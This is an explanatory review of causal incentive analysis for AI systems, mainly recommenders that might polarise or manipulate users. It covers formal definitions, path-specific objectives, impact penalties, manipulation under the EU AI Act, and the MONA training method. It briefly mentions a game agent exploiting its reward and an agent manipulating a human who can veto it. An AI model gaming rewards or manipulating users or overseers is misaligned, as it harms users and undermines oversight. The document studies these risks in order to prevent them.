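# Causal incentive properties in practice: the difficulty of specifying them and of building AI systems that satisfy them

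## What is a causal incentive property?

A causal incentive property is a condition on what an AI system has reason to influence, or to respond to, given its objective and its environment. Researchers state these conditions with causal models, which are diagrams and equations that record what affects what. For example, a property might require that a content recommender gain nothing by changing its users' opinions, or that a model for predicting students' grades have no incentive to let their race alter its predictions. Other properties require that an incentive be present, such as a robot having a reason to respond to its off switch.

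Such conditions matter because designers rarely write down everything they care about. They give a system a number to maximise, and a capable system may raise it in ways that nobody wanted. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes an agent in the racing game Coast Runners that learned to collect power-ups repeatedly instead of finishing the course. That fault is obvious to anyone watching, but a recommender that gets clicks by making people angrier is harder to catch, since each post may look harmless on its own. An analyst of incentives therefore uses the objective and the environment to work out whether the unwanted behaviour would raise the number. This analysis doesn't require access to the system's internals and can be done before the system is trained.

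In this literature, an "agent" is a system that picks actions to score well on an objective. The claim that an agent has an incentive is about which actions score best, and implies nothing about feelings or wishes.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that shows a user either a political or an apolitical post. The post, D, affects the user's opinion, O, and both affect clicks, U, so the arrows are D → O, O → U and D → U. The post therefore affects clicks both directly and through opinion, and only the effect through opinion worries the designers.

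Suppose every user starts out moderate. An apolitical post leaves the user moderate, while a political post polarises them. The chances of a click, using invented numbers, are as follows.

| Post shown | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Political | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Carey uses a lawn to illustrate how this differs from observing the value. Suppose a sprinkler works half the time, and seeing healthy grass raises the probability that it is working to 90%. Transplanting healthy grass from somewhere else would leave that probability at 50%, because an intervention on the grass cuts the arrows that lead into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

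In the recommender, showing the user a political post, do(D=political), polarises them and gets a click with probability 0.8. If one could also set the user's opinion to moderate, do(O=moderate), the same post would get a click with probability 0.4.

The main definition below uses a nested counterfactual, which is the value an outcome would take if one variable were as it would have been under a different action, while the rest followed the actual action. If the recommender shows the political post, for example, a nested counterfactual is the clicks it would get if the user's opinion were as it would have been after the apolitical post. Everitt and colleagues write this quantity as $U_{O_d}$, where d is the alternative post. Computing it starts with the opinion under d, which is moderate. A moderate user clicks the political post, the one actually shown, with probability 0.4. No real user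 is ever in that position, since in this model a political post always polarises, but the quantity still has a definite value in the model.

### Adding a decision and a goal

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are the agent's decisions and others are its utility, the quantity it maximises. In the recommender, D is the decision, U is the utility, and O is an ordinary node. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before it chooses.

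A structural causal influence model adds the numbers that the diagram lacks. It gives every variable except the decisions a function, and gives every variable a chance factor to account for whatever the model leaves out. For the recommender, the function for opinion returns "polarised" after a political post and "moderate" otherwise. The chance factor for clicks is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. A polarised user clicks a political post if the number is 8 or less, a moderate user clicks it if the number is 4 or less, and any user clicks an apolitical post if the number is 5 or less.

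Writing the probabilities this way, rather than in a table, lets us use the same draw for the actual case and the counterfactual one. On a draw of 6, the polarised user clicks the political post but would have scrolled past it had they stayed moderate. Carey explains that interventions alone cannot settle counterfactual questions, because two models can give the same result for every intervention and still give different answers about counterfactuals.

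The decision has no function until the agent supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility. Here the recommender observes nothing, and its expected utility is 0.8 if it shows the political post and 0.5 if it shows the apolitical one, so the optimal policy is to show the political post.

### The instrumental control incentive

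An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence a variable because the agent's action changes its utility by way of that variable. Everitt and colleagues define it for models with a single decision. There is such an incentive on a variable X, in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (the observations the agent has before it), if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,].$$

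The right side is the utility the agent can expect when it acts optimally. The left side is the utility it could expect if X alone behaved as though the agent had chosen d instead. The formula leaves open which d to use. In an earlier version of the definition, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) states that it is enough for some alternative decision d to make the two sides differ.

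For the recommender, the right-hand side is 0.8. If d is the apolitical post and opinion is held at what it would have been after that post, the value falls to 0.4. Because the two values differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

Switching from the apolitical to the political post raises the chance of a click by 0.3. If the user's opinion stayed moderate, the switch would lower the chance by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, but the change in opinion adds 0.4. Without the polarisation, then, the recommender would do better with the apolitical post. This is the idea behind the path-specific objective, a training objective that counts only the effects that reach the reward along permitted paths.

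Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive reading of an instrumental control incentive in an explainer for the Causal Incentives Working Group. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through a given variable and one that acts through everything else. There is an instrumental control incentive on the variable if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

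The condition in the definition is "not equal", so the influence need not help the agent. Suppose moderate users clicked political posts with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4. The political post would still be the best choice at 0.8, and holding opinion at moderate would raise the figure to 0.9. This counts as an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the recommender would score better if its post did not affect opinion. The definition therefore identifies variables through which the agent's choice matters, but not which way the agent would push them.

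The definition also leaves out side effects. Suppose polarised users quarrel with their relatives, and the quarrels don't affect clicks. The optimal policy causes quarrels, but there is no instrumental control incentive on them.

Checking the definition directly requires every number in the model, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone often suffices. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions and probabilities compatible with the diagram produces the incentive.

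Half of the proof is nearly immediate. If no path leads from the decision to X, the choice of d cannot change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X cannot change the utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal. The other half shows that for any diagram with a path from the decision through X to the utility, one can build a model in which the two sides differ. Carey's thesis lets the decision be 0 or 1 and sets each later variable on the path equal to the one before it. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal choice is 1, and giving X the value it would have had under 0 lowers utility to 0.

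A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers in the model are, but a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. For example, if users click the apolitical post with probability 0.9, the recommender's graph stays the same, but the optimal policy is now to show that post. Its clicks do not depend on opinion, so the incentive disappears even though the path D → O → U remains.

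### The response incentive

Response incentives concern what lies upstream of a decision, whereas instrumental control incentives concern what lies downstream. To illustrate a response incentive, the example needs something for the recommender to observe, so suppose it can see whether the user follows politics. Users who do behave as in the table. Other users click an apolitical post with probability 0.5 and a political post with probability 0.1, whatever their opinion. The optimal policy now shows political posts to users who follow politics and apolitical posts to the rest.

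A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision while the policy is held fixed. Formally, $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some intervention do(X=x) and some setting ε of the chance factors. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. In the example, turning a follower into a non-follower switches the post from political to apolitical under the only optimal policy, so there is a response incentive on following politics.

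The extension also shows why the earlier definition includes a "decision context". The instrumental control incentive on opinion remains for followers but not for everyone else, because the best post for everyone else is the apolitical one, and opinion does not affect its clicks.

An agent can have a response incentive on a variable it doesn't observe. If age affects whether people follow politics, then intervening on age can change what the recommender sees and therefore what it shows. An agent may also observe something it has no reason to use. If the recommender also sees an account number that has no connection to clicks, it has an optimal policy that ignores the number.

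The graphical criterion captures both points. One deletes the arrow into the decision from every observation that cannot matter. An observation cannot matter if the graph's structure ensures that it carries no further information about the utility that the decision affects once the decision and the other observations are known. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains.

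Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. The diagram admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the model, but none on gender, which is. Removing high school from the inputs removes the incentive on race. Response incentives are related to counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's race or gender would not change the decision about them. Every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute.

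Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. A response incentive on race is undesirable in an admissions system. Designers do want one on a shutdown instruction, because without it at least one optimal policy ignores the instruction.

### Where the ideas came from

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make good choices. Everitt and colleagues instead draw the diagram for a machine learning system, to predict what a system that optimises the objective would do. The interventions and counterfactuals come from the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The statistician Philip Dawid had already combined influence diagrams with such models in 2002, under the name "functional influence diagram". *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a parallel development through Koller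 and Milch, who included several agents in one diagram.

The first paper on AI incentives in this line of work, by Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg in 2019, used two earlier notions. An agent had an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it would gain from being able to set the variable at will, and an "observation incentive" if it would gain from seeing the variable's value. Carey and colleagues objected the following year that both notions apply even when the agent has no way to set or observe the variable. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. They proposed instead the control incentive, which requires that the agent can influence the variable, and the response incentive, which requires that the variable can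 influence the agent. *Agent Incentives* merged the 2019 and 2020 material into the definitions given above.

Carey and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Carey then worked. The group has released PyCID, a Python package for analysing the diagrams.

### From a property to a working system

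The theorems start from a diagram and an objective and settle which incentives are possible. A team that wants a recommender with the property in it has more to do than that:

1. Choose what to protect. Opinion is one candidate, but so are mood, attention and the range of subjects a user cares about, and users may be glad of some changes in all of these.
2. Draw the graph. If the team leaves out an arrow from posts to opinion, the criterion will clear a system that it ought to flag.
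3. Write an objective under which the forbidden route does not pay.
4. Estimate the terms in that objective. In the example, this means finding the 0.4, the click rate of someone who has seen a political post and whose opinion has stayed where it was.
5. Train a system on the objective. The definitions describe optimal policies, and training produces whatever it produces.
6. Test the finished system, to find out whether it behaves as an agent without the incentive would.

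Everitt and colleagues acknowledged the second step, writing that the causal relationships must be known. They added that this is less of a burden than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. This is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, but the arrow from posts to opinion depends on users' psychology.

Three years later, Carey's thesis reviewed what others had built, though it included no AI experiments of its own. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues had shown in a toy model that a path-specific objective can reduce how much a recommender changes its users' preferences. Ward and colleagues had devised a behavioural counterpart of the instrumental control incentive and applied it to language models. There were also proposals to use the concepts for measuring manipulation and for safety audits. Carey judged that the works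 that tried to turn the theory into practical specifications were "relatively limited in number", and that nobody yet knew how well they would succeed. He attributed this mainly to missing knowledge, since most leading AI systems do not use causal models and data on how users' preferences evolve may be expensive to collect.

This deserves some weight because it comes from one of the working group's two founders, who had every reason to make the list as long as he could. But it dates from June 2024, and the list would be longer now.

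The clearest addition is *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval reward, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the action to be. The paper uses the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues to prove how this changes the agent's incentives. At each step, an ordinary agent has a control incentive on the current state and reward and on all later ones, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state and its two current rewards. The diagram has a practical use here because it shows what the training method is supposed to achieve, and the proof establishes that the method achieves it in theory. A reproduction,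 *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), examines a weakness noted in the original paper. The more the approval depends on how actions turned out, the weaker the guarantee may become, until the method is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

Other recent papers use related ideas. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) draws on the influence diagram papers to prompt language-model agents, and leaves the training objective unchanged. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes the rewards. It equalises expected reward across pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details which should not affect the correct answer, and this is close to removing a response incentive. It finds that models become more consistent without giving worse responses. *Resist and Update* (2026) clamps features inside the network to get language models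 from three model families to resist pressure and still respond to evidence. This changes what a model responds to but leaves in place any incentives its training created.

Some attempts encounter problems before any system is trained. *The Veto Variable* (2026) diagrams a human who watches an agent's conduct and may veto it. The path criterion flags both an agent that wins the human's trust by behaving well and one that manipulates the human, because both affect the outcome through what the human observes.

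Carey's judgement still stands, with the substantial exception of MONA, which combines a proof in the diagrams with a method for training systems. MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence any later state or reward. It is harder to protect one specific thing, such as a user's opinion, while leaving the system free to plan ahead about everything else, and the main demonstration of that is still the toy recommender of 2022.

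## What should a system be forbidden to aim at?

Before a team can remove an incentive, it has to decide which incentives are unacceptable. A recommender can influence users to raise its metrics by earning their loyalty with good posts or by changing their politics to get more clicks, but only the first is part of its job. To capture this difference, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the environment into a robust state, which the system may try to control, and a delicate state, which it should have no incentive to control. They tested their method on a toy recommender simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in which users' loyalty is robust and their preferences are delicate.

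### Delicate state

A state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily have bad results. If designers can say exactly which values of a state are bad, they can penalise those values and need no special method. An incentive to influence a state is also not much of a worry when that influence does little damage.

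Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- *Not ordered.* There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, or it may be unethical to build one into a system. Political views are an example.
- *Vague.* A ranking may exist that designers do not trust themselves to write down. Most people would rather be cheerful than miserable, but a recommender with a reward for cheerful users would have a reason to hide bad news.
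- *Unenforceable.* The designers may know the right reward and be unable to make it stick. If the delicate state is the physical implementation of the reward function, an agent that rewrites it may also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- *Illegal.* The law may ban the reward. A trading system that deliberately moves the price of an asset may be committing market manipulation.
- *Structural.* Designers may keep a system out of some matter because of its role, much as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. Another case is a performance score that a second system relies on, since the score is worth less if the first system works to raise it.

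It is easy to define a rise in price, but people disagree deeply about which political views are better. In each case, designers can avoid writing the difficult reward if they can instead remove the system's incentive to influence the price or the views.

A system can have an incentive to influence a delicate state even when its reward leaves that state out. The recommender in the earlier example was rewarded only for clicks, but it had an incentive to influence opinion.

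Choosing what to call delicate is also harder than the definition suggests. If the team protects users' opinions but forgets their moods, the recommender may still gain by making people angry. Protecting everything in the user's head would also forbid the recommender to aim at loyalty. The approach assumes that deliberate influence on a delicate state is dangerous, and also that the state is stable, meaning that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm.

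### Three demands on a recommender

Suppose the team decides that the restriction should cover users' opinions. It could demand that the recommender not change them, that it not try to change them, or that it change them only in ways the user would endorse. Even in ordinary cases, a recommender can satisfy one of these demands while violating another.

| What the recommender does | Do not change opinions | Do not try to change them | Change them only as the user would endorse |
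|---|---|---|---|
| Polarises users because polarised users click more | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden unless endorsed |
| Polarises users as a by-product of showing posts they would click anyway | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden unless endorsed |
| Steers a user towards a taste the user has asked to acquire | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Hides posts so that a user keeps their present opinion | Depends on the baseline | Forbidden | Forbidden unless endorsed |

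Changing one of the earlier numbers produces the by-product case. With the original numbers, a recommender that ignores its effect on opinion shows the apolitical post and polarises nobody. If moderate users click political posts with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4, the same recommender shows the political post and polarises everyone, without any incentive to do so. A team that cares about whether the system exploits users may accept this, but one that cares about how users end up will find it unsatisfactory.

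The third row is a problem for anyone who wants to forbid all deliberate influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns which order of maths exercises helps students most. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't pursue it. Farquhar and colleagues can answer that designers need not protect knowledge of maths, because a test can measure it and so it isn't subtle. This answer works for maths but not for a user who wants to acquire a taste for opera, because taste is the sort of thing they would call delicate.

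### Impact measures

One way to enforce the demand not to change opinions is an impact measure, a penalty for moving a variable away from a baseline. The system then maximises

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(w, w'),$$

where $w$ is the variable's actual value, $w'$ is its baseline value, δ is a distance between them and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let the distance be 1 if the user's opinion differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise, and let λ be 1. In the original example, with a moderate baseline, the political post now scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the apolitical post still scores 0.5. The recommender shows the apolitical post.

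A ban on impact incentives, unlike a ban on control incentives, also covers side effects. Carey says there is an "impact incentive" on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable, on average, more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. The variable need not contribute to the utility. In the earlier example, the family quarrels did not affect clicks, but there was still an impact incentive on them, which a penalty on quarrels would reduce.

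Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in another explainer for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out two faults with the penalty. First, the incentive to influence opinion remains. Opinion now affects the score through the penalty as well as clicks, so it still lies on a path from the decision to the utility. A penalty can even create a control incentive where there was none. Once the team penalises quarrels, the recommender can raise its score by preventing them.

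The other fault is that the system gains a reason to prevent natural change. Suppose a user starts out moderate, and a friend's arguments will polarise them by evening with probability 0.6. The recommender can also show a calming post, which gets fewer clicks but cuts that probability to 0.1. The table gives the scores under two baselines, the user's starting opinion and the opinion they would have held after the apolitical post. It assumes the calming post never polarises anyone who would otherwise have stayed moderate.

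| Post | Chance of a click | Chance the user ends up polarised | Score against starting opinion | Score against opinion after the apolitical post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Political | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Calming | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

If change is measured from the user's starting opinion, the recommender's best choice is the calming post, so it interferes in an argument between two friends. It leaves the argument alone under the other baseline, because the friend would have polarised the user in the baseline world too.

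The better baseline reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a recommended post introduces a user to rock climbing, and the baseline is a world in which the user saw only inert posts and never discovered climbing. The recommender then gains if the user loses interest in climbing. Ward and colleagues warn that such a system may try to stop users from developing new interests. They contrast it with a path-specific objective, which gives the system no reason to cause or prevent the change.

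Carey does not think resistance to change is always a fault. If politically motivated creators are drawing users into extremism, a team may want its recommender to suppress their posts, and a system that merely doesn't aim to change users' opinions won't do that. He recommends an impact measure when the team can clearly specify how the variable should behave, and a path-specific objective when the worry is that the system itself will manipulate users. This advice is sensible, but a state that a team can specify clearly is no longer subtle. For the subtle states that prompted the approach, resistance to change is a real fault.

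Researchers have tried to make the penalty more selective. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on past interactions to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and defines a set of acceptable changes, called "safe shifts". One candidate for that set is the natural shift, which is how users would have changed without the system's interference. In simulated experiments, the model effectively estimated users' preferences and how they would respond to new recommenders.

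"Without the system" could mean random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise this difficulty about the earlier work, which has the same lead author as their own. They add that natural shifts may themselves make people more polarised. Choosing a baseline therefore involves a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical setting.

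### Preferences about preferences

The remaining demand is that users judge which changes are welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because some users like the way a recommender has changed them.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may have a guilty pleasure, such as a film they enjoy but wish they didn't, or may dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Ashton and Franklin distinguish this from a preference about one's future tastes. One of them has a preference of the second kind, since he or she dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them, but a person with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it. People also care how their views change.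 A user might be happy to reach a new opinion by reading widely but resent reaching the same opinion because a feed steered them there.

A recommender could display a warning about how a post is likely to change users and require their permission before showing it, much like the content warnings in film classifications. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone whose behaviour suggested a love of 1970s musicals could mark that behaviour as an anomaly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, or asking them after a change whether they approve of it.

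However, the system may influence the answers. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first influence the meta-preference and then change the preference with the user's permission. In a causal graph, this is a path from the posts through the meta-preference to the permission and on to the reward, so the path criterion admits an instrumental control incentive on the meta-preference. Asking afterwards is more vulnerable to this influence, since a user whom the feed has radicalised may be delighted with the result.

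Ashton and Franklin offer some reassurance that meta-preferences tend to be steadier than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness can change that wish too. It is not known how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences, and their paper proposes the approach without building it. A team could reduce the risk by recording users' wishes before the system starts to act on them, or by treating meta-preferences as delicate state. The second option uses the causal method to protect the user's judgement, then relies on that judgement for everything else. This combination seems more promising than either method alone.

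Respecting users' meta-preferences would not settle every case. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that platforms lose money when users get their wish to spend less time on them. Some meta-preferences may also be unethical to respect, such as a wish to become more hostile to some group of people.

### Is manipulation "intentional and covert influence"?

Simply forbidding manipulation would not spare a team these choices, even though people already use the word for the wrong kind of influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and each of these causes problems.

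A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never do so if it has too little data or training, and a system without that incentive could manipulate someone by fluke if its initial settings are random. Requiring intent, which roughly means that the system plans how its behaviour will serve an objective, would exclude such flukes, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. A test for harm requires someone to decide which changes are bad. Making organ donation the default raises registrations by relying on people's inertia, and observers disagree about whether that is harmful.

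Ward and colleagues use two of the four criteria, treating manipulation as influence that is intentional and covert. They think content recommenders can meet this definition because training rewards them for influencing users by any means, including appeals to bias and emotion, but they say it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

A commenter on Ward and colleagues' post objected that "covert" has no objective test. The commenter argued that any recommended post might appeal to the biases of the wrong person, so the label depends on the observer or on social norms, and a recommender could not be optimised to avoid it. The commenter proposed defining manipulation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket, the set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. This definition sounds more objective, but it would still need a rule for which crossings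 count as infiltration, because ordinary arguments also cross that boundary.

A good reply to the objection is that, under the definition, influence must be both intentional and covert to count as manipulation. A system that does not intend to influence preferences is therefore not manipulating them, whatever "covert" means, so designers can remove the intent and leave "covert" undefined. Ward and colleagues use the definition this way when they recommend path-specific objectives.

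The objection also conflates two ideas. Carroll, Chan and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A post can inflame someone who knows exactly what it is for, so an inflammatory post need not be covert. Researchers can at least measure awareness by asking people what they noticed, although the question may prompt them to say yes. They can also use how poorly people understand the system as a rough proxy for covertness. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues concede that it is hard to say, independently of context, what a person must be unaware of, which could be how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that there is a system at all. The reader is therefore right that covertness would make a poor training target.

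Manipulation may not have to be covert. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a guilt trip, which works on people who can see what is happening. They regard covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes fails, and Ashton and Franklin also hold that people can be manipulated while aware of it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would call influence coercion if the person notices it and does not accept it. But they also describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, and a guilt trip usually leaves several.

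### Objective and effect in EU law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

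The original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and the word "effect" was added later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal analyses. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), either the objective or the effect is enough if the other conditions hold.

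The objective may belong to the system's provider, to whoever deploys it, or to the system itself, including an implicit objective that nobody programmed. It differs from the product's stated purpose because companies rarely advertise an intention to manipulate, so the evidence would have to come largely from the design. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to influence what people buy with brief visual flashes and inaudible signals.

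An objective that a system picked up in training would be harder to prove. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to an AI system based on its designers' or users' intentions, the product's purpose, or the system's foreseeable effects. An incentive analysis could help by showing that distorting users' decisions would raise the system's reward. Because systems do not always act on their incentives, an authority would also want evidence that this one consistently did.

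To establish an effect, an authority needs a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm, which need not have happened yet. It does not need evidence of intent. For example, a well-being chatbot might push users into excessive exercise even though its provider meant it to keep them healthy. The European Commission wants authorities to consider the circumstances, the science and any information about the system's impact in real life. They would normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but would look at particular individuals where the system tailors its influence.

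"A decision they would not otherwise have taken" is a counterfactual, like those in the incentive definitions. The most direct evidence would come from comparing users exposed to the technique with similar users who were not. But the legal standard is lower than a researcher's, because showing that the system is capable of the distortion is enough. Authorities would also ask whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

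Purpose still matters under the effect branch, because the technique itself must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". The Commission reads "purposefully" as including manipulation that a system learned without anyone intending it, and cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues. But it excludes incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions, so a recommender that polarises users as a by-product may escape the ban. Removing an incentive is not a complete defence, because a deceptive technique with a harmful enough effect is unlawful whatever the system was aiming at.

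The law is consistent with the guilt-trip argument about covertness, because it can apply even when people notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. It also leaves room for changes that people endorse. For example, the Commission would allow a system to teach a language by subliminal techniques, provided that it is open about this and users freely consent.

Most small shifts of opinion would fall below the threshold of significant harm, though the guidelines count cumulative effects. It is still uncertain how much evidence a regulator will require. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under Article 5. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its interpretation.

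## Where does the causal graph come from?

Once a team has decided to protect users' opinions, it needs a causal graph of how posts affect opinions and how opinions affect clicks. If the graph is wrong, the team may draw the wrong conclusion about the incentive and never notice, because two graphs that imply different incentives can fit the same data equally well.

### Two graphs that fit the same data

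Everitt and colleagues show this with a small example, which Carey also uses. An agent chooses D, which can be 0 or 1, and another variable, W, always copies D. The utility could be U = W + D, in which case W affects it, or U = 2D, in which case W has no effect.

| | U = W + D | U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow from W to U | Yes | No |
| Utility if the agent chooses 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility if the agent chooses 1 | 2 | 2 |
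| Utility if the agent chooses 1 and someone sets W to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Instrumental control incentive on W | Yes | No |

The two models give the same utility for each choice, even if the agent chooses at random, so no record of its choices and their results can show which model is right.

The models still differ on the incentive. D = 1 is the best choice in both. If the agent chose D = 1 but W took the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility would fall to 1 in the first model but stay at 2 in the second. An experimenter could distinguish the models by setting W to 0 while the agent chooses 1.

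The recommender has the same problem. In the original example a political post polarises everyone who sees it, so the click logs contain only polarised users who saw political posts, with a click rate of 0.8, and moderate users who saw apolitical ones, with a click rate of 0.5. The rates could differ because polarisation makes people click more, or because people like political posts regardless of their opinions. The recommender has an incentive to influence opinion only in the first case. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to keep users moderate while showing them political posts, and see whether the click rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4.

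Some real users would stay moderate after a political post, so real logs would include some of the missing cases. But these users may also care less about politics, which would lower their click rate for a different reason.

The direction of an arrow also affects which incentives are possible. Everitt and colleagues describe two variables, W and Y, that always have the same value. In their example, there can be a response incentive on Y if Y causes W, but not if W causes Y, because changing Y then no longer changes anything the agent sees. The data are again identical in both cases. They add that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time, so a graph that was right when the team drew it may go out of date as users get used to the feed.

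### Choosing the variables

An experiment on opinion also requires a definition of opinion. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and set. They also want variables to be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. A graph with separate nodes for "opinion" and "extremism" would break this rule, since nobody can hold moderate opinions and be an extremist.

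Kenton and colleagues give users' preferences as a good example of a variable worth including in a graph. But preferences are hard to measure, because developers see clicks, and a click may reflect a lasting taste or just a misleading headline. Nobody can set a preference directly either. An experimenter could show people articles until their survey answers changed, but the articles might also change their mood or their trust in the platform.

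Whether there is an incentive on a user's opinion can depend on what the team counts as "opinion". Suppose political posts make users both angry and polarised, and the extra clicks come entirely from the anger. If the team draws one node for the user's state of mind, there is an instrumental control incentive on that node. If it draws separate nodes for anger and opinion, only the anger node has the incentive. Both graphs are accurate, but the team will conclude that the recommender has an incentive to change opinions only if it counts anger about politics as part of a political opinion.

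Merging nodes also limits what the team can ask. A graph that leaves out opinion, with a single arrow from posts to clicks, still gives the right click rates but can't answer questions about opinion. If the team merges opinion with loyalty, it can no longer permit influence on one and forbid it on the other, as Farquhar and colleagues wanted to do. Splitting nodes allows finer questions, but the number of pairs to check for an arrow grows quickly, from three with three variables to 45 with ten.

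### Finding the decisions by experiment

An influence diagram must also show which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. This can be hard to work out for software with many parts, so Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30%. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. It will also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

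These experiments change a mechanism, which is the rule that determines a variable from its causes, and the mouse can adapt to the change. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, gives it no chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues add a node to the graph for each variable's mechanism. They draw an arrow from one mechanism to another if changing the first changes the second with the rest held fixed.

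To distinguish the mouse's goal from its means, we can cut a variable off from its effects and check whether the mouse still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph, and the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is, so getting the cheese is the utility. The mouse's choice of direction is the decision, because its mechanism is the one that adapts.

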